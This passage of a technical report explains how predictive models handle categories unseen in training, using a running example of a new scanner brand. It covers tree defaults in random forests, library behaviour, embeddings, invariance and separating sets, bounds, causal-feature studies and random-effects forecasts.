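**A shared bucket** pools rare categories before training and puts unseen categories in the same pool. If the engineer pools every brand with fewer than 40 scans, the bucket contains 50 scans from B and C, 23 of them from patients with the disease, which gives a rate of 0.46. Zumel and Mount explain the intuition that unseen categories are probably rare ones, and that rare ones may behave alike. This seems reasonable for small postal districts but is harder to defend for a scanner brand that is missing only because it is new and may soon be common.

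The model may also have other inputs, such as spot size. If it adds the effects of brand and spot size, a large spot raises the prediction for brand D by the same amount as for every other brand. The model then assumes that spot size has the same effect on the new machines, in addition to its assumption about their average disease rate.

### Absent levels in decision trees

A decision tree sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions and predicts from the training cases that ended up in the same group. Some trees can use categories without converting them to numbers, for example by asking whether the brand is A or B. Such a question has no natural answer for a brand that was absent from the cases used to choose it. *Random Forests, Decision Trees, and Categorical Predictors* (Au, 2017) calls this the absent levels problem, where "level" means category.

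A level can be absent at a split for three reasons:

- It exists in the population, but the training set happens to contain no cases of it.
- It is in the training set but not in the sample used for one particular tree. A random forest averages many trees and trains each on cases drawn at random with replacement. A brand with only one scan in a large training set is missing from about 37 per cent of such samples.
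- It is in the tree's sample, but earlier splits sent all its cases elsewhere. In the first table of this report, brand C occurs only with small spots. Once a tree has separated small spots from large ones, the large-spot branch contains no brand C scans.

The third reason means that a new combination of familiar values can cause the same difficulty as a new brand.

Au traced what two programs did in these cases: the original random forest code by Leo Breiman and Adele Cutler, and the R package randomForest. *Q* categories can be divided into two groups in 2^(*Q*−1) − 1 ways, which is over 500 trillion for the 50 US states. When the outcome is a number, the software can find the best division by squared error by sorting the categories by their average outcome and trying only the cuts along that order, 49 of them for the states. The categories with lower averages go left, so the left branch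 always predicts a lower value than the right one.

Both programs set the average of an absent category to zero. This had no effect on the choice of split, but it determined which branch new cases in that category followed. If all outcomes are positive, like prices, zero lies below every cut, so absent categories always go left and tend to get predictions that are too low. If all outcomes are negative, as when the same amounts are recorded as losses, absent categories always go right and the predictions tend to be too high. From version 4.6-9, randomForest subtracted the mean from the outcomes before fitting. Zero then stood for the training average, so an absent category went wherever an average one would have gone. This is a milder assumption, but Au notes that it doesn't address the problem explicitly.

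Outcomes with two classes caused a similar bias. For variables with more than ten categories, randomForest sorted the categories by their share of the first class and gave absent ones a share of zero. These absent categories always went left, towards the second class, so swapping the order of the two classes could change the predictions. For variables with fewer categories, the programs tried every division in a fixed order and kept the first of any that tied. Divisions that differ only in where they put an absent category always tie, and the first one tried put it on the right, with the last category in the list. Reordering the brands could therefore change a prediction.

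Au compared seven ways of handling absent levels:

- always go left
- always go right
- stop at the split and predict from all the training cases that reached it
- follow the branch with more training cases
- choose a branch at random, with probabilities proportional to their numbers of training cases
- follow both branches and average the results with the same weights
- convert the categories to one-hot columns before training

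He trained 1,000 forests on each of three data sets and predicted each case using only the trees that had not trained on it. Each percentage below compares a method with the best of the four middle methods in the same run, averaged over the runs.

The first data set contains the prices of 159 cars from 1985. Always going left, which the programs did at the time because prices are positive, increased the root mean squared error by 6.2 per cent. One-hot coding increased it by 2.2 per cent. Following both branches was the best of the four middle methods, and stopping at the split was the worst. Always going right did very well, but Au attributes this to the method's tendency to predict high prices, which happened to suit these cars.

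The second dataset records how 424 members of the US House of Representatives voted on a 2016 bill about Puerto Rico's debt. The inputs are party, state and two measures of ideology. Always going left made a "Yes" prediction more likely, only because "Yes" was the second class. It reduced the area under the ROC curve (AUC) by 1.5 per cent and the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on how many of the predicted "Yes" votes are correct, by 3.7 per cent. Of the four methods, following the larger branch gave the best AUC, while choosing at random gave clearly the best area under the precision-recall curve. Seven members were the only ones from their states, so the trees that predicted their votes had no training data from those states, as with brand D.

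The third task is to assign each of 72 Pittsburgh bridges to one of seven types. Performance is measured by log loss, which penalises a model for giving the true type a low probability. Going left was 0.7 per cent worse than the best middle method, going right 1.9 per cent worse, and one-hot coding 4.5 per cent worse. Either the larger branch or the random choice was the best of the four in 999 of the 1,000 runs.

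Au concluded that none of the five alternatives was best everywhere but that all were better than always going left or right. His figures don't fully support this, because on the bridges data one-hot coding did worse on average than either. He recommended the random choice as a stopgap for software and one-hot coding for users whose software did not handle the problem. The data sets are small, and most of the absences came from resampling and earlier splits, so the percentages are a poor guide to the harm from a truly new category. They show that a hidden default can change a model's accuracy by several per cent.

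### What current software does

The programs Au tested are old. The documentation for current libraries usually states how they treat an unknown category, but the treatment still differs between libraries.

By default, scikit-learn's *OneHotEncoder* raises an error when it encounters an unseen category. The user can instead have it encode the category as all zeros or assign it to the bucket of infrequent categories, which falls back to zeros if no training category was infrequent. Version 1.6 added an option that works like the bucket option but also issues a warning. category_encoders, a related Python library, encodes unseen categories by default without raising an error.

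scikit-learn can also number the categories, and the user can choose a number for unknown ones. If A, B and C are 0, 1 and 2 and unknown brands are 3, a tree that treats the codes as ordinary numbers will always send brand D the same way as brand C, because no cut learned from the training codes can separate 2 from 3. With −1 for unknown brands, it would always go with brand A. Au warned in 2017 that scikit-learn would acquire the absent levels problem if its trees learned to split on categories directly. A copy of the source code of scikit-learn now includes a kind of split that stores the set of categories going left.

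XGBoost and LightGBM are libraries for boosting, which builds trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it. Since September 2025, according to XGBoost's release notes *3.1.0 (2025 Sep 22)*, a trained XGBoost model has stored its categories and used them to recode new data. This keeps the coding of known categories consistent, but XGBoost's guide *Categorical Data* explains that there is no valid code for a new category. The guide recommends retraining as the best and simplest approach. It also suggests including an artificial "unknown" category during training, or using expert knowledge to map the new category to a similar known one. If a code outside the valid range still reaches the model, XGBoost treats it like a category that the split did not select.

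The automatic recoding did not cover the R interface as of version 3.1, and the guide shows how this can cause errors. R numbers the categories present in the data, so a category can have one number in training and another at prediction. If a hospital's file contains only brands A, B and D, R will number them 1, 2 and 3 unless the user sets the list of categories beforehand. Brand D then gets 3, which was the valid code for brand C in training, so XGBoost treats it as brand C.

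LightGBM's *Advanced Topics* states that the library treats an unseen category as a missing value. A GitHub user reports that missing categorical values follow the right-hand branch at a split, and asks for at least a warning, because the model returns a prediction of unknown quality even when several inputs are missing. *Missing Values*, a page in the documentation of the H2O machine-learning platform, describes a different rule. If the training data had no missing values, a case with an unseen category follows the branch with more training cases. Otherwise, it follows the branch that best suited the training cases with missing values. Suppose staff often forget to record the scanner's brand in emergencies, when disease is common. A scan from the new brand D would then follow the same branch as the emergency scans with no recorded brand, even though its own brand is known.

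CatBoost, another boosting library, uses a form of target encoding for variables with many categories. For a yes-or-no outcome, it adds a preset constant called the prior to the number of positive cases in the category, then divides the sum by the number of cases plus one. For a new category both counts are zero, so its code equals the prior. With a prior of 0.5, brand D would get 0.5, not the overall rate of 0.33.

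Tabular foundation models are a newer alternative to trees. TabPFN, for example, is a neural network pretrained on a very large number of artificial tables. It reads a user's training table together with the new rows and predicts outcomes for those rows without refitting. If the training table lacks brand D, the output for it must depend on the pretraining and on how the software encodes the label. *Categorical variables*, part of the documentation for the commercial data platform Dataiku, says that the platform can pass raw categories to XGBoost, LightGBM and TabICL (another tabular foundation model) and let them handle unseen values. The same platform may therefore treat a new category in three different ways, depending on the model.

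Older encodings are still used with newer models. In *TabDAG*, Volkova, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2026) had a language model write programs that create new inputs for CatBoost, TabPFN and a neural network called TabM. These programs could include target encodings fitted only on the training rows. A target encoding needs a default value for categories missing from those rows, and here the code written by the language model can set that default.

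### Embedding tables and under-trained tokens

A neural network often represents a category by an embedding, a short list of numbers that the network learns along with its other parameters. Kuo and Richman, who used embeddings to predict the size of flood insurance claims, explain that an embedding can place similar categories close together, whereas one-hot coding treats every category as equally different from every other. The network stores the embeddings as rows of a table and looks up the row for each case's category.

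Training can place a category near similar ones only if the training data includes cases from that category. Suppose each row holds a single number *e*, and the network predicts a disease rate of 0.4 + 0.5*e*. Training has set *e* to −0.4 for brand A, −0.2 for B and 0.6 for C, which gives the correct rates. If the engineer reserved a row for brand D, no training scan used it, so prediction errors never changed its random starting value. A starting value of −0.5 gives a rate of 0.15 and a value of 0.8 gives 0.80, so two networks that agree on every known brand could predict very different rates for brand D. Some training methods also shrink all parameters steadily towards zero, which would bring the prediction for brand D close to 0.4. If there is no row for brand D, the lookup fails.

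A common remedy is to train a row for "unknown" by hiding the brand of some randomly chosen training scans. Because the scans are chosen at random, training fits the row to the average rate, about 0.33. This relies on the same assumption as target encoding. Another remedy computes the embedding from a description of the category, so that a new category gets a meaningful vector (discussed in a section below).

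Language models contain a very large table of this kind. Its categories are tokens, the words and word fragments into which the software divides a text. Developers usually choose the tokens before training the model, often from a different collection of text, so some tokens hardly ever occur in training and their vectors stay close to their initial values. In 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins reported that some GPT-3 models could not repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username that had its own token, and that one model replied "distribute" instead.

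Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, developed a way to find under-trained tokens automatically. Many models use a second table of vectors to score every token as a possible next word. Training lowers the scores of tokens that do not come next, which pushes the vectors of tokens that never occur in much the same direction and makes them alike. Land and Bartolo used this similarity and other signs in the models' parameters to pick out suspicious tokens, then asked each model to repeat them. They found under-trained tokens in models from many developers.

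These tokens are an extreme case of a rare category, since the model has a row for each of them but almost no data to train it. An unfamiliar scanner brand seldom causes the same failure in a language model, because the tokenizer splits a name that has no token of its own into shorter pieces, most of which occurred often in training. The model can then use the spelling of the name and anything in its training text about the manufacturer, while a one-hot column provides neither.

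## Assuming the outcome does not depend on the category

The defaults in the previous section all contain hidden assumptions about brand D. An engineer can also choose an assumption explicitly. The most common choice is invariance, which means that once we know certain measured variables, the category makes no further difference to the outcome. Formally, there is a set *S* of measured variables such that *Y* is independent of *C* given *S*. If *S* contains only the size of the spot, then a small spot indicates the same probability of disease on every brand, including brands not yet built.

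This identifies the prediction for brand D in two lines:

P(*Y* | *S* = *s*, *C* = D) = P(*Y* | *S* = *s*)

P(*Y* | *S* = *s*) = P(*Y* | *S* = *s*, *C* is A, B or C)

The first line uses the independence assumption to drop brand D, and the second uses it to bring in the known brands. The training data determine the last expression if they contain the value *s*. In the running example, the disease rate on brand D must be 0.2 for small spots and 0.6 for large ones under this assumption, which rules out both the low world and the high world.

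A model that ignores the brand and uses every other feature also makes this assumption, with all those features in *S*. Choosing the variables in *S* is difficult in practice, because either adding or omitting a variable can destroy invariance.

### Which variables qualify

A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. Suppose the manufacturer of brand D sells mainly to clinics for older people, and age affects the risk of disease:

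brand → age → disease

Disease is more common among brand D's patients because they are older. But among patients of the same age, the brand provides no further information about disease, so age qualifies for *S*.

Now suppose instead that the brand affects how bright the image is, and so does the disease:

brand → brightness ← disease

Even when the disease is unrelated to the scanner brand, the probability of disease given a bright scan can differ between brands. Suppose 30 per cent of patients have the disease whatever the brand, and scans from the known brands are bright for 80 per cent of diseased patients and 20 per cent of healthy ones. The probability of disease given a bright scan is then 0.24/0.38, or 0.63. If scans from a new brand, D, are bright for 90 per cent of diseased patients and 60 per cent of healthy ones, the probability for that brand is only 0.27/0.69, or 0.39, but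 a model trained on the known brands would still predict 0.63.

In general, *S* is a separating set if it blocks every path between *C* and *Y*. If a path runs through a variable like age, including that variable in *S* blocks the path. If two arrows on the path meet at a variable, like brightness, the path is already blocked, and including that variable (or anything it affects) opens it. If both graphs above hold at once, age alone is a separating set, but age and brightness together are not. Some effects of the disease can also safely join age in *S*, such as a blood test that responds to the disease and has nothing to do with the scanner.

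Leaving out brightness discards information about the disease. Magliacane and colleagues call this loss the incomplete information bias, and the error from applying an outdated rule the transfer bias. In the example, a model that ignores brightness predicts 0.3 for everyone, and its average squared error on the disease rate for brand D is about 0.019. A model that uses brightness does worse, with an error of about 0.040. But if brand D's images were only slightly brighter than usual, say bright for 85 per cent of diseased patients and 25 per cent of healthy ones, the model that uses brightness would have an error below 0.001, compared with about 0.065 for the one that ignores it. A separating set therefore protects against large changes but can be a poor choice when the changes are small.

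### Searching for a separating set without the graph

Engineers rarely know the whole causal graph. Magliacane and colleagues developed a method that looks for a separating set without it. The method requires complete data from the known categories and, from the new category, measurements of everything except the outcome. Because those outcomes are missing, nobody can directly test whether a set separates the new category from the outcome, so the method relies on a second context variable that varied within the training data.

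Suppose the training data come from mice that received different doses of one drug, and the task is to predict a blood measurement *Y* in mice that received a new drug, using two other blood measurements, *X*₁ and *X*₃. In the training data, the dose is related to *Y*, but not among mice with the same *X*₁. The dose is also unrelated to *X*₃ among mice with the same *Y*. Under the assumptions below, this pattern implies that *X*₁ affects *Y* and that *Y* affects *X*₃. If the new drug does not affect *Y* directly, it can affect *Y* only through *X*₁, so *X*₁ is a separating set. Using *X*₃ for prediction is risky because the new drug might affect it, as brand D affects brightness.

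The method relies on these main assumptions:

- The system variables do not affect the context variables, and the two kinds share no hidden causes.
- The independences in the data are exactly those that the causal graph implies. No two influences happen to cancel out.
- Every independence that involves *Y* in the known categories also holds in the new one.
- The new category has no direct effect on *Y*.

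Magliacane and colleagues describe the last assumption as strong but think the task is generally impossible without something like it. They find it reasonable for gene knockouts when the task is to predict the activity of a different gene, since switching off a gene should directly affect only that gene's own activity. An effect is direct if it does not pass through any measured variable. A scanner does not cause the disease, but if brand D's patients are older and nobody recorded their ages, the arrow from brand to disease counts as direct. Measuring more of the relevant variables therefore makes the assumption easier to satisfy.

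The program ranks all sets of features by how well they predict *Y* in the known categories. It passes the sets in that order to an automatic theorem prover, together with the independences in the data and the assumptions written as logical rules. The prover may show that a set is separating, show that it is not, or fail to decide. The program uses the first set proved to be separating, or makes no prediction if there is none. Gaps in support can make this kind of reasoning harder. *Causal Modeling in Multi-Context Systems* (2024) examines how differences in the values that contexts cover affect which causal graphs the data can identify.

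The method gave an answer in 121 of 200 simulated random linear systems, each with three system variables. The baseline was a random forest that chose its features by predictive accuracy alone. The advantage of the separating sets over this baseline grew with the size of the change in the new category. When the new category was very similar to the old ones, the method had no advantage and seemed to do worse.

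The real data were blood measurements from 441 ordinary mice and about 10 mice for each of 13 gene knockouts. The researchers made 1,000 small data sets from them, each with three measurements and two knockouts, and hid the outcome for one of the knockouts. The method gave no prediction for 170 of these data sets and did about as well as the comparison on the rest. This is weak evidence for the method, although ten mice per knockout are very few for testing independences. The program could handle only about seven variables on a laptop.

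### When the new category is a decision system

When a hospital starts using an algorithm to warn doctors about high-risk patients, it creates a new category, "alarm on". All its past outcomes come from "alarm off". Unlike a scanner, the alarm is supposed to change the outcome, so *Y* will usually depend on the category even among patients with the same features *X*. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) proves that data on *X* and *Y* from one category do not identify the average outcome in the other.

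They then look for extra variables *Z* that carry the alarm's whole effect. The obvious candidate is the action that the doctor takes. If the alarm affects patients only through this action, then *Y* is independent of the category given *X* and *Z*, and the pair {*X*, *Z*} is what they call a domain pivot. The average outcome with the alarm on is then

E[*Y* | *X*, on] = sum over all *z* of E[*Y* | *X*, *Z* = *z*, off] × P(*Z* = *z* | *X*, on)

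The first factor comes from past patients. The second comes from the new category but involves no outcomes, so the hospital can measure it before switching the alarm on. The hospital could show the prediction to one doctor and record which treatment that doctor would choose, while a second doctor, who has not seen the prediction, treats the patient.

Boeken and colleagues prove that with these measurements the new average is identifiable if and only if the independence holds. They assume that every combination of *X* and *Z* that occurs in the new category also occurred in the old one. *Z* must also include anything else that influences both the action and the outcome, such as a symptom the doctor noticed. The hospital cannot test the independence before deployment, because it has no outcomes with the alarm on.

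In their example, patients have one feature *X*, spread evenly between 0 and 1. If doctors do not act, the probability of a bad outcome is 1/(1 + e^−(*X* − 1/2)), which rises from 0.38 to 0.62 and averages 0.50. A model trained on these patients predicts a risk above one half whenever *X* is above one half. The alarm warns the doctors about that half of the patients, and their action always prevents the bad outcome. Bad outcomes now occur only among the other half, whose average risk is 0.44, so the overall rate falls to 0.22. The effect of deployment is 0.22 − 0.50 = −0.28.

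Suppose the hospital later retrains the model on the new records, using only *X* and *Y*. Patients with a high *X* no longer have bad outcomes, so the new model predicts that they are safe and gives no warnings. The rate returns to 0.50, and the effect of retraining is +0.28. (The paper prints a rate of about 1/33 and effects of −0.47 and +0.47. These values fit a risk curve about 23 times as steep as the one in its formula.) Recording the action helps a model distinguish patients who were never in danger from patients whom the doctors protected.

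However, the example does not meet the condition on combinations. Nobody takes the action before deployment, so there are no data from that period on what it achieves. After deployment, every patient with a high *X* receives it, so there are no data on what would happen to these patients without it. Their risk without the action could be estimated by extending a curve fitted to low-*X* patients, but this requires an assumption about the curve's shape. The pre-deployment records would include data on the action's effect if doctors had sometimes taken it before there was an alarm, as they often do in real hospitals.

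### Invariant so far

The main objection is that invariance across the known categories does not prove invariance in the next one. In the mouse example, *X*₁ and *X*₃ together predict *Y* equally well at every dose of the first drug, because the dose acts only through *X*₁. A new drug that acts directly on *X*₃ would ruin the prediction. Magliacane and colleagues use this case against an earlier method by Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, which assumes that a set of predictors invariant across the known categories will stay invariant. Similarly, if the makers of brands A, B and C calibrate their machines alike, brightness will pass every invariance test across those three brands and then fail on brand D.

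Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* that no amount of data from the known categories can show whether a set is invariant in the new one. Their example is predicting skin cancer from two causes and two symptoms in a population with a different skin tone. Skin tone changes how one symptom appears, and nobody knows whether it changes the other. If it does, only the causes are safe to use; otherwise, the causes and the second symptom together form the best invariant set. Finding out which is the case requires knowledge about skin or labelled cases from the new population (covered in a later section).

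Invariant risk minimization, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, was an influential attempt to learn invariance from data. It was designed for inputs such as images, where a single pixel is not a sensible candidate for *S*. A neural network computes new features from the image, and training penalises the network if the best classifier on those features differs between known categories. The penalty was meant to make the network drop features like brightness.

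The method needs at least two training categories with enough data in each, and its theory assumes that no hidden cause affects both the features and the outcome. In 2021 Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski found that in linear models the method can fail unless there are more training categories than unstable features. They also found that a nonlinear network can satisfy the method's criterion almost perfectly on the known categories and still behave like an ordinary model on data that differ enough from them.

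The inventors of invariant risk minimization also introduced a benchmark, Colored MNIST, in which a model must tell handwritten digits below five from the rest. The digit's colour matches the answer 80 or 90 per cent of the time in the training images, but only 10 per cent of the time in the hardest test. *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2026) collects results for this test. When researchers tune both methods using only data from the training categories, ordinary training is 10.0 per cent accurate and invariant risk minimization 10.2 per cent. Both models rely on colour, which gives the wrong answer for 90 per cent of the test images.

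### Bounds when there is no single answer

Weaker assumptions than invariance can still limit the possible answers. Suppose the risk of disease for a patient with a small spot also depends on smoking, which nobody recorded. On every brand, the rate is 0.5 for smokers and 0.1 for non-smokers. On the known brands, a quarter of these patients smoke, so the average rate is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.2. If we don't know how many of brand D's patients smoke, spot size is not a separating set, but the rate for small spots on brand D must still be between 0.1 and 0.5. A prediction of 0.3 therefore has a squared error of at most 0.04, whereas the best possible guarantee with no assumptions is 0.25.

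*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) develops this approach for general causal graphs. The user supplies a graph and marks which variables may behave differently in the new category. An algorithm then searches all the causal models that fit the graph and the training data for the one in which a given predictor does worst. If the graph is right, the predictor's error in that model is an upper bound on its error in the new category.

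One example has a yes-or-no outcome with ten measured causes and two other measured variables, *W* and *Z*. *W* shares a hidden cause with the outcome, and its behaviour changes between categories. *Z* takes the value of the outcome nine times out of ten and the value of *W* the rest of the time. The table gives the error rates of three predictors.

| Predictor uses | First known category | Second known category | New category |
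|---|---|---|---|
| The ten causes and *W* | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| The ten causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| *Z* only | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The first predictor performs best in training but is close to guessing in the new category. Predicting from the causes alone is perfectly stable but not very accurate. *Z*, an effect of the outcome, is not strictly invariant because it depends partly on the unstable *W*. But it can be wrong only when it copies *W*, so its error cannot exceed 10 per cent in any category where the copying rule is unchanged. A method that accepts only invariant sets would reject *Z*, even though computing bounds on its error would show that it is useful.

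The smoking example was easy because it gave the rates for smokers and non-smokers. If nobody recorded smoking, only the average of 0.2 can be estimated from the training data. The average would also be 0.2 if half the patients smoked, with a rate of 0.4 for smokers and zero for everyone else. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim study this situation by splitting a prediction into abduction, which infers the hidden variable from the features, and deduction, which predicts the outcome from the features and the hidden variable. The data determine only the combined result, so changing the estimate of one part requires a matching change in the other, which they call the abduction-deduction entanglement. Their main assumption is that deduction is the same in every category and only abduction changes.

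Their method applies this to images through a game between two programs. The first program proposes a classifier, and the second constructs a possible new category that is consistent with the training data and on which the classifier does badly. The first program then retrains its classifier to minimise its error on the worst of the categories constructed so far. These steps repeat until the worst error stops changing. With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, the final classifier has the smallest possible worst-case error over all the new categories that the assumptions allow.

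These assumptions are demanding. Abduction and deduction must both be nearly linear functions of a neural network's features. A transformation of a specific form must also match the images of each category with those of every other, so that every image has a counterpart in each of the other categories. The method can encourage this condition on support among the known categories, but nobody can check it for the new one, as Jalaldoust and Bareinboim acknowledge. They do prove that the guarantee weakens only gradually if the match is approximate.

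Colored MNIST was built to have the structure the method assumes. On its hardest test, the method was 76 per cent accurate, while the 14 methods it was compared with were all at about 10 per cent. A model using shape alone could do little better than 76 per cent, because the benchmark deliberately mislabels a quarter of the digits. The method had no advantage on PACS, a more natural dataset where a model trains on three of four styles (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches) and must recognise objects in the fourth. It averaged 84.6 per cent there, compared with 85.5 for ordinary training. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim suggest that a picture's style partly changes how its content determines the label, so the method's assumption of invariance does not quite hold.

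### Causal features against all features

If all the direct causes of an outcome are known and the new category does not change how they produce it, those causes form a separating set. Many researchers therefore expected models based on causes to work better in new domains. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 prediction tasks with tabular data, covering health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. In each task, they held out certain domains for testing.

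They sorted the features by hand, using published research. "Causal" features almost certainly affect the outcome, and the outcome is unlikely to affect them. The "arguably causal" set adds features that plausibly affect the outcome or may both affect it and be affected by it. In the diabetes task, where the domains are racial groups, the four causal features include education and past smoking. Obesity and diet are only arguably causal, because a diagnosis can change how people live. High blood pressure is anti-causal, meaning that diabetes contributes to it.

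In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature were the most accurate in both familiar and new domains, up to the margin of error. Models that used the arguably causal features came second, and those that used only the causal features came last. Moving to a new domain also reduced accuracy no more for the models with every feature than for the others. In seven tasks, the models with only causal features did little more than predict the most common answer for everyone. Adding anti-causal features improved accuracy in the new domains in all five tasks that had any. Invariant risk minimization and four related methods, which could be run on eight tasks, never beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features.

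In a task of predicting whether students answer a question correctly, removing the feature for the skill being tested, such as rounding, improved accuracy in the new domain, although this skill is clearly a cause of the result. This was the only task in which any of the 500 random feature subsets that Nastl and Hardt tried clearly beat the full set.

They do not think their results contradict the theory. They think data of this kind seldom meet its assumptions, and that supporters of causal methods now need to find real data sets where these methods do better. They also offer a simple explanation. If domains differ only in how common each kind of case is, the best predictor in one domain is the best in all of them, so it makes sense to use every feature. This is the "New proportions" column in the first table of this report, and it is a case of invariance with all the features in *S*.

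The study compares the choices available to practitioners and tests invariance itself less directly. The causal sets were often tiny, with 5 of 7,491 features in two of the hospital tasks. An incomplete list of causes may not be a separating set, as in the earlier census example with education withheld. Kostin and colleagues give two reasons why ordinary training often predicts better. The invariant features usually cannot be identified from the known categories, and even the right ones may predict poorly in the particular place where someone wants to use them. In simulations by Nastl and Hardt, causal features predicted better only when the shift was strong, which agrees with the results for simulated systems above.

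Hidden causes are another possible explanation. *When Shift Happens* (2025), which cites the study, names confounding as the cause in its subtitle. In the smoking example, a smoker's cough may have no effect on the disease, but it helps identify who smokes. If brand D's patients smoke more than others, a model that includes the cough can adjust its predictions, while a model restricted to recorded causes cannot.

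Newer tests are more favourable to causal methods, but none repeats the comparison on the same scale. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) trains an intensive care model on patients aged up to 75, using only variables presumed to be direct causes, and reports high accuracy on older patients. However, age is a numerical input, so predicting for older patients is easier than predicting for a new hospital.

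*CAFE* (2026) comes closer to the problem of an unseen category. Its system builds new features from existing ones, guided by an approximate causal graph. The researchers trained it on census data from California and tested it in Texas and Ohio, and also trained it on data from 2014 and tested it on data from 2018. The system kept between 91.4 and 95.2 per cent of its original performance. A rival system that builds features from correlations did worse than using the raw features in two of the three tests. The causal graph is only a soft guide, so this result is compatible with the finding that discarding non-causal features does harm.

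Causal features have also done well in language models, where researchers can examine the mechanism itself. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) uses signals from inside a model to predict whether it will answer correctly. On unfamiliar kinds of input, the signals that contribute causally to the answer were the most reliable predictors. With people and hospitals, researchers usually have to rely on judgement to decide which features are causes.

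## Treating a new category as another draw from the same population

Invariance requires the scanner's brand to make no difference once we know certain variables. A weaker assumption is that each brand shifts the outcome by its own amount, and that these shifts are draws from a single population of brands that includes brand D. Statisticians call such categories exchangeable. Their order carries no information, so any of them could equally well have been missing from the training data. Unlike the slope assumption discussed earlier, this assumption gives the same prediction however we number the brands.

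The best-known version is the random-effects model. Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, treat it as an example of sampling in two layers, where we first draw a distribution for each category and then draw cases from that distribution. In its simplest form,

outcome = *μ* + *b* + *e*

where *μ* is the overall mean, *b* is the category's effect and *e* is individual noise. Category effects have mean zero and standard deviation *τ*, the noise has mean zero and standard deviation *σ*, and all the draws are independent. With features in the model, *μ* becomes a function of them. Invariance is then the special case where *τ* is zero.

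### The forecast for a ninth brand

Suppose the outcome is the thickness of the heart's wall, as measured on the scan, and engineers have 100 scans from each of eight scanner brands. Suppose also that the brand effects have a standard deviation of 2 mm, and that measurements from different patients scanned on the same brand have a standard deviation of 1 mm. A ninth brand then comes on the market.

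None of the 800 scans says anything about the ninth brand's own effect, whose expected value is zero. The prediction with the smallest expected squared error is therefore *μ*, which the engineers estimate by averaging the eight brand means. For one patient on the new brand, the error of this forecast has three independent parts: the new brand's effect, the patient's own noise, and the error in the estimate of *μ*. Their variances add up:

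forecast variance = *τ*² + *σ*² + (*τ*² + *σ*²/*n*)/*k*

Here *k* is the number of known categories and *n* the number of cases in each. The last term is the variance of an average of *k* brand means, each of which differs from *μ* by its brand's effect plus the averaged noise of *n* patients. In the example the total variance is 4 + 1 + 4.01/8, or about 5.5, so the standard deviation is 2.35 mm. If effects and noise are normally distributed, 90 per cent of forecasts will be within 3.9 mm of the actual value.

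| Known brands | Scans per brand | Standard error of the overall mean (mm) | Standard deviation of the forecast error (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0.79 | 2.37 |
| 8 | 100 | 0.71 | 2.35 |
| 8 | 10,000 | 0.71 | 2.35 |
| 80 | 10 | 0.23 | 2.25 |
| 800 | 1 | 0.08 | 2.24 |
| 1 | 800 | 2.00 | 3.00 |

Collecting a hundred times as many scans from the same eight brands reduces the forecast's standard deviation by less than 0.001 mm. Spreading the original 800 scans over 80 brands cuts the standard error of the overall mean by two thirds. But even with unlimited brands, the forecast's standard deviation would be √5, or 2.24 mm, because the new brand's effect and the patient's noise remain. Treating the original 800 scans as independent would give a standard error of 0.08 mm for the overall mean, which is nine times too small.

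More brands also help to estimate *τ*, which the calculation above treated as known. If eight brand means have a standard deviation of 2 mm, a 95 per cent confidence interval for *τ* runs from about 1.3 to 4.1 mm. With 80 brands it runs from 1.7 to 2.4 mm. The range of 3.9 mm is therefore somewhat optimistic for engineers with only eight brands.

The same model partially pools known brands. It estimates a brand's effect as the gap between the brand's mean and the overall mean, multiplied by *n*/(*n* + *σ*²/*τ*²). This is the target-encoding formula with *m* set to *σ*²/*τ*². In the example, the multiplier is 0.998 for a brand with 100 scans, 0.8 for a brand with one, and zero for a brand with none.

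### A correct average and an honest range

Without further assumptions, an engineer who wanted odds on the low and high worlds had to get them from outside the data. If the brands are exchangeable, the engineer can estimate those odds from the known brands, because the spread among them is evidence about the spread among brands not yet seen. With enough known brands, the data identify the distribution that brand D's effect comes from, but not the effect itself. The forecast is the same for every new brand. It is right on average over many new brands but may be well off for any particular one.

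This matters to a hospital that buys a single machine, since all its patients share the same brand effect. Suppose the engineers knew *μ*, *τ* and *σ* exactly and gave every new patient the range *μ* ± 3.7 mm, which contains 90 per cent of values when averaged over brands. On a new brand with an effect of zero, the range would contain nearly every patient's value. On a brand with an effect of 3 mm it would contain 75 per cent of them, and on a brand with an effect of 4 mm only 37 per cent. About one brand in 22 has an effect of at least 4 mm in either direction.

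### Learning theory for a population of domains

Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*, make the same assumption without normal distributions or additive effects. In their framework, a distribution over domains generates the joint distribution of features and outcomes in each training domain, and later in the new one. Their motivating case is the analysis of blood samples, where each patient is a domain. Experts have labelled the cells of past patients, and the software must label the cells of the next patient. (The classifier also uses a summary of the new patient's unlabelled cells, an idea for a later section.)

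They prove a limit on the gap between a classifier's average training loss and its expected loss on a new domain, which holds for a whole class of classifiers at once. Without its constants and most of its dependence on the chosen confidence level, the limit is

gap ≤ (log *N*/*n*)^(*a*/2) + 1/√*N*

where *N* is the number of domains, *n* is the number of cases in each, and *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how smoothly the method compares domains. Unlimited cases per domain remove the first term but leave the second untouched, and halving the second takes four times as many domains. The random-effects model behaves in the same way, since the standard error of its overall mean approaches *τ*/√*k* as *n* grows. The survey *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021) points out that the bound generally becomes larger if all the data come from one domain instead of many. The last row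 of the table above shows the same effect, and with a single brand the engineers could not estimate *τ* at all.

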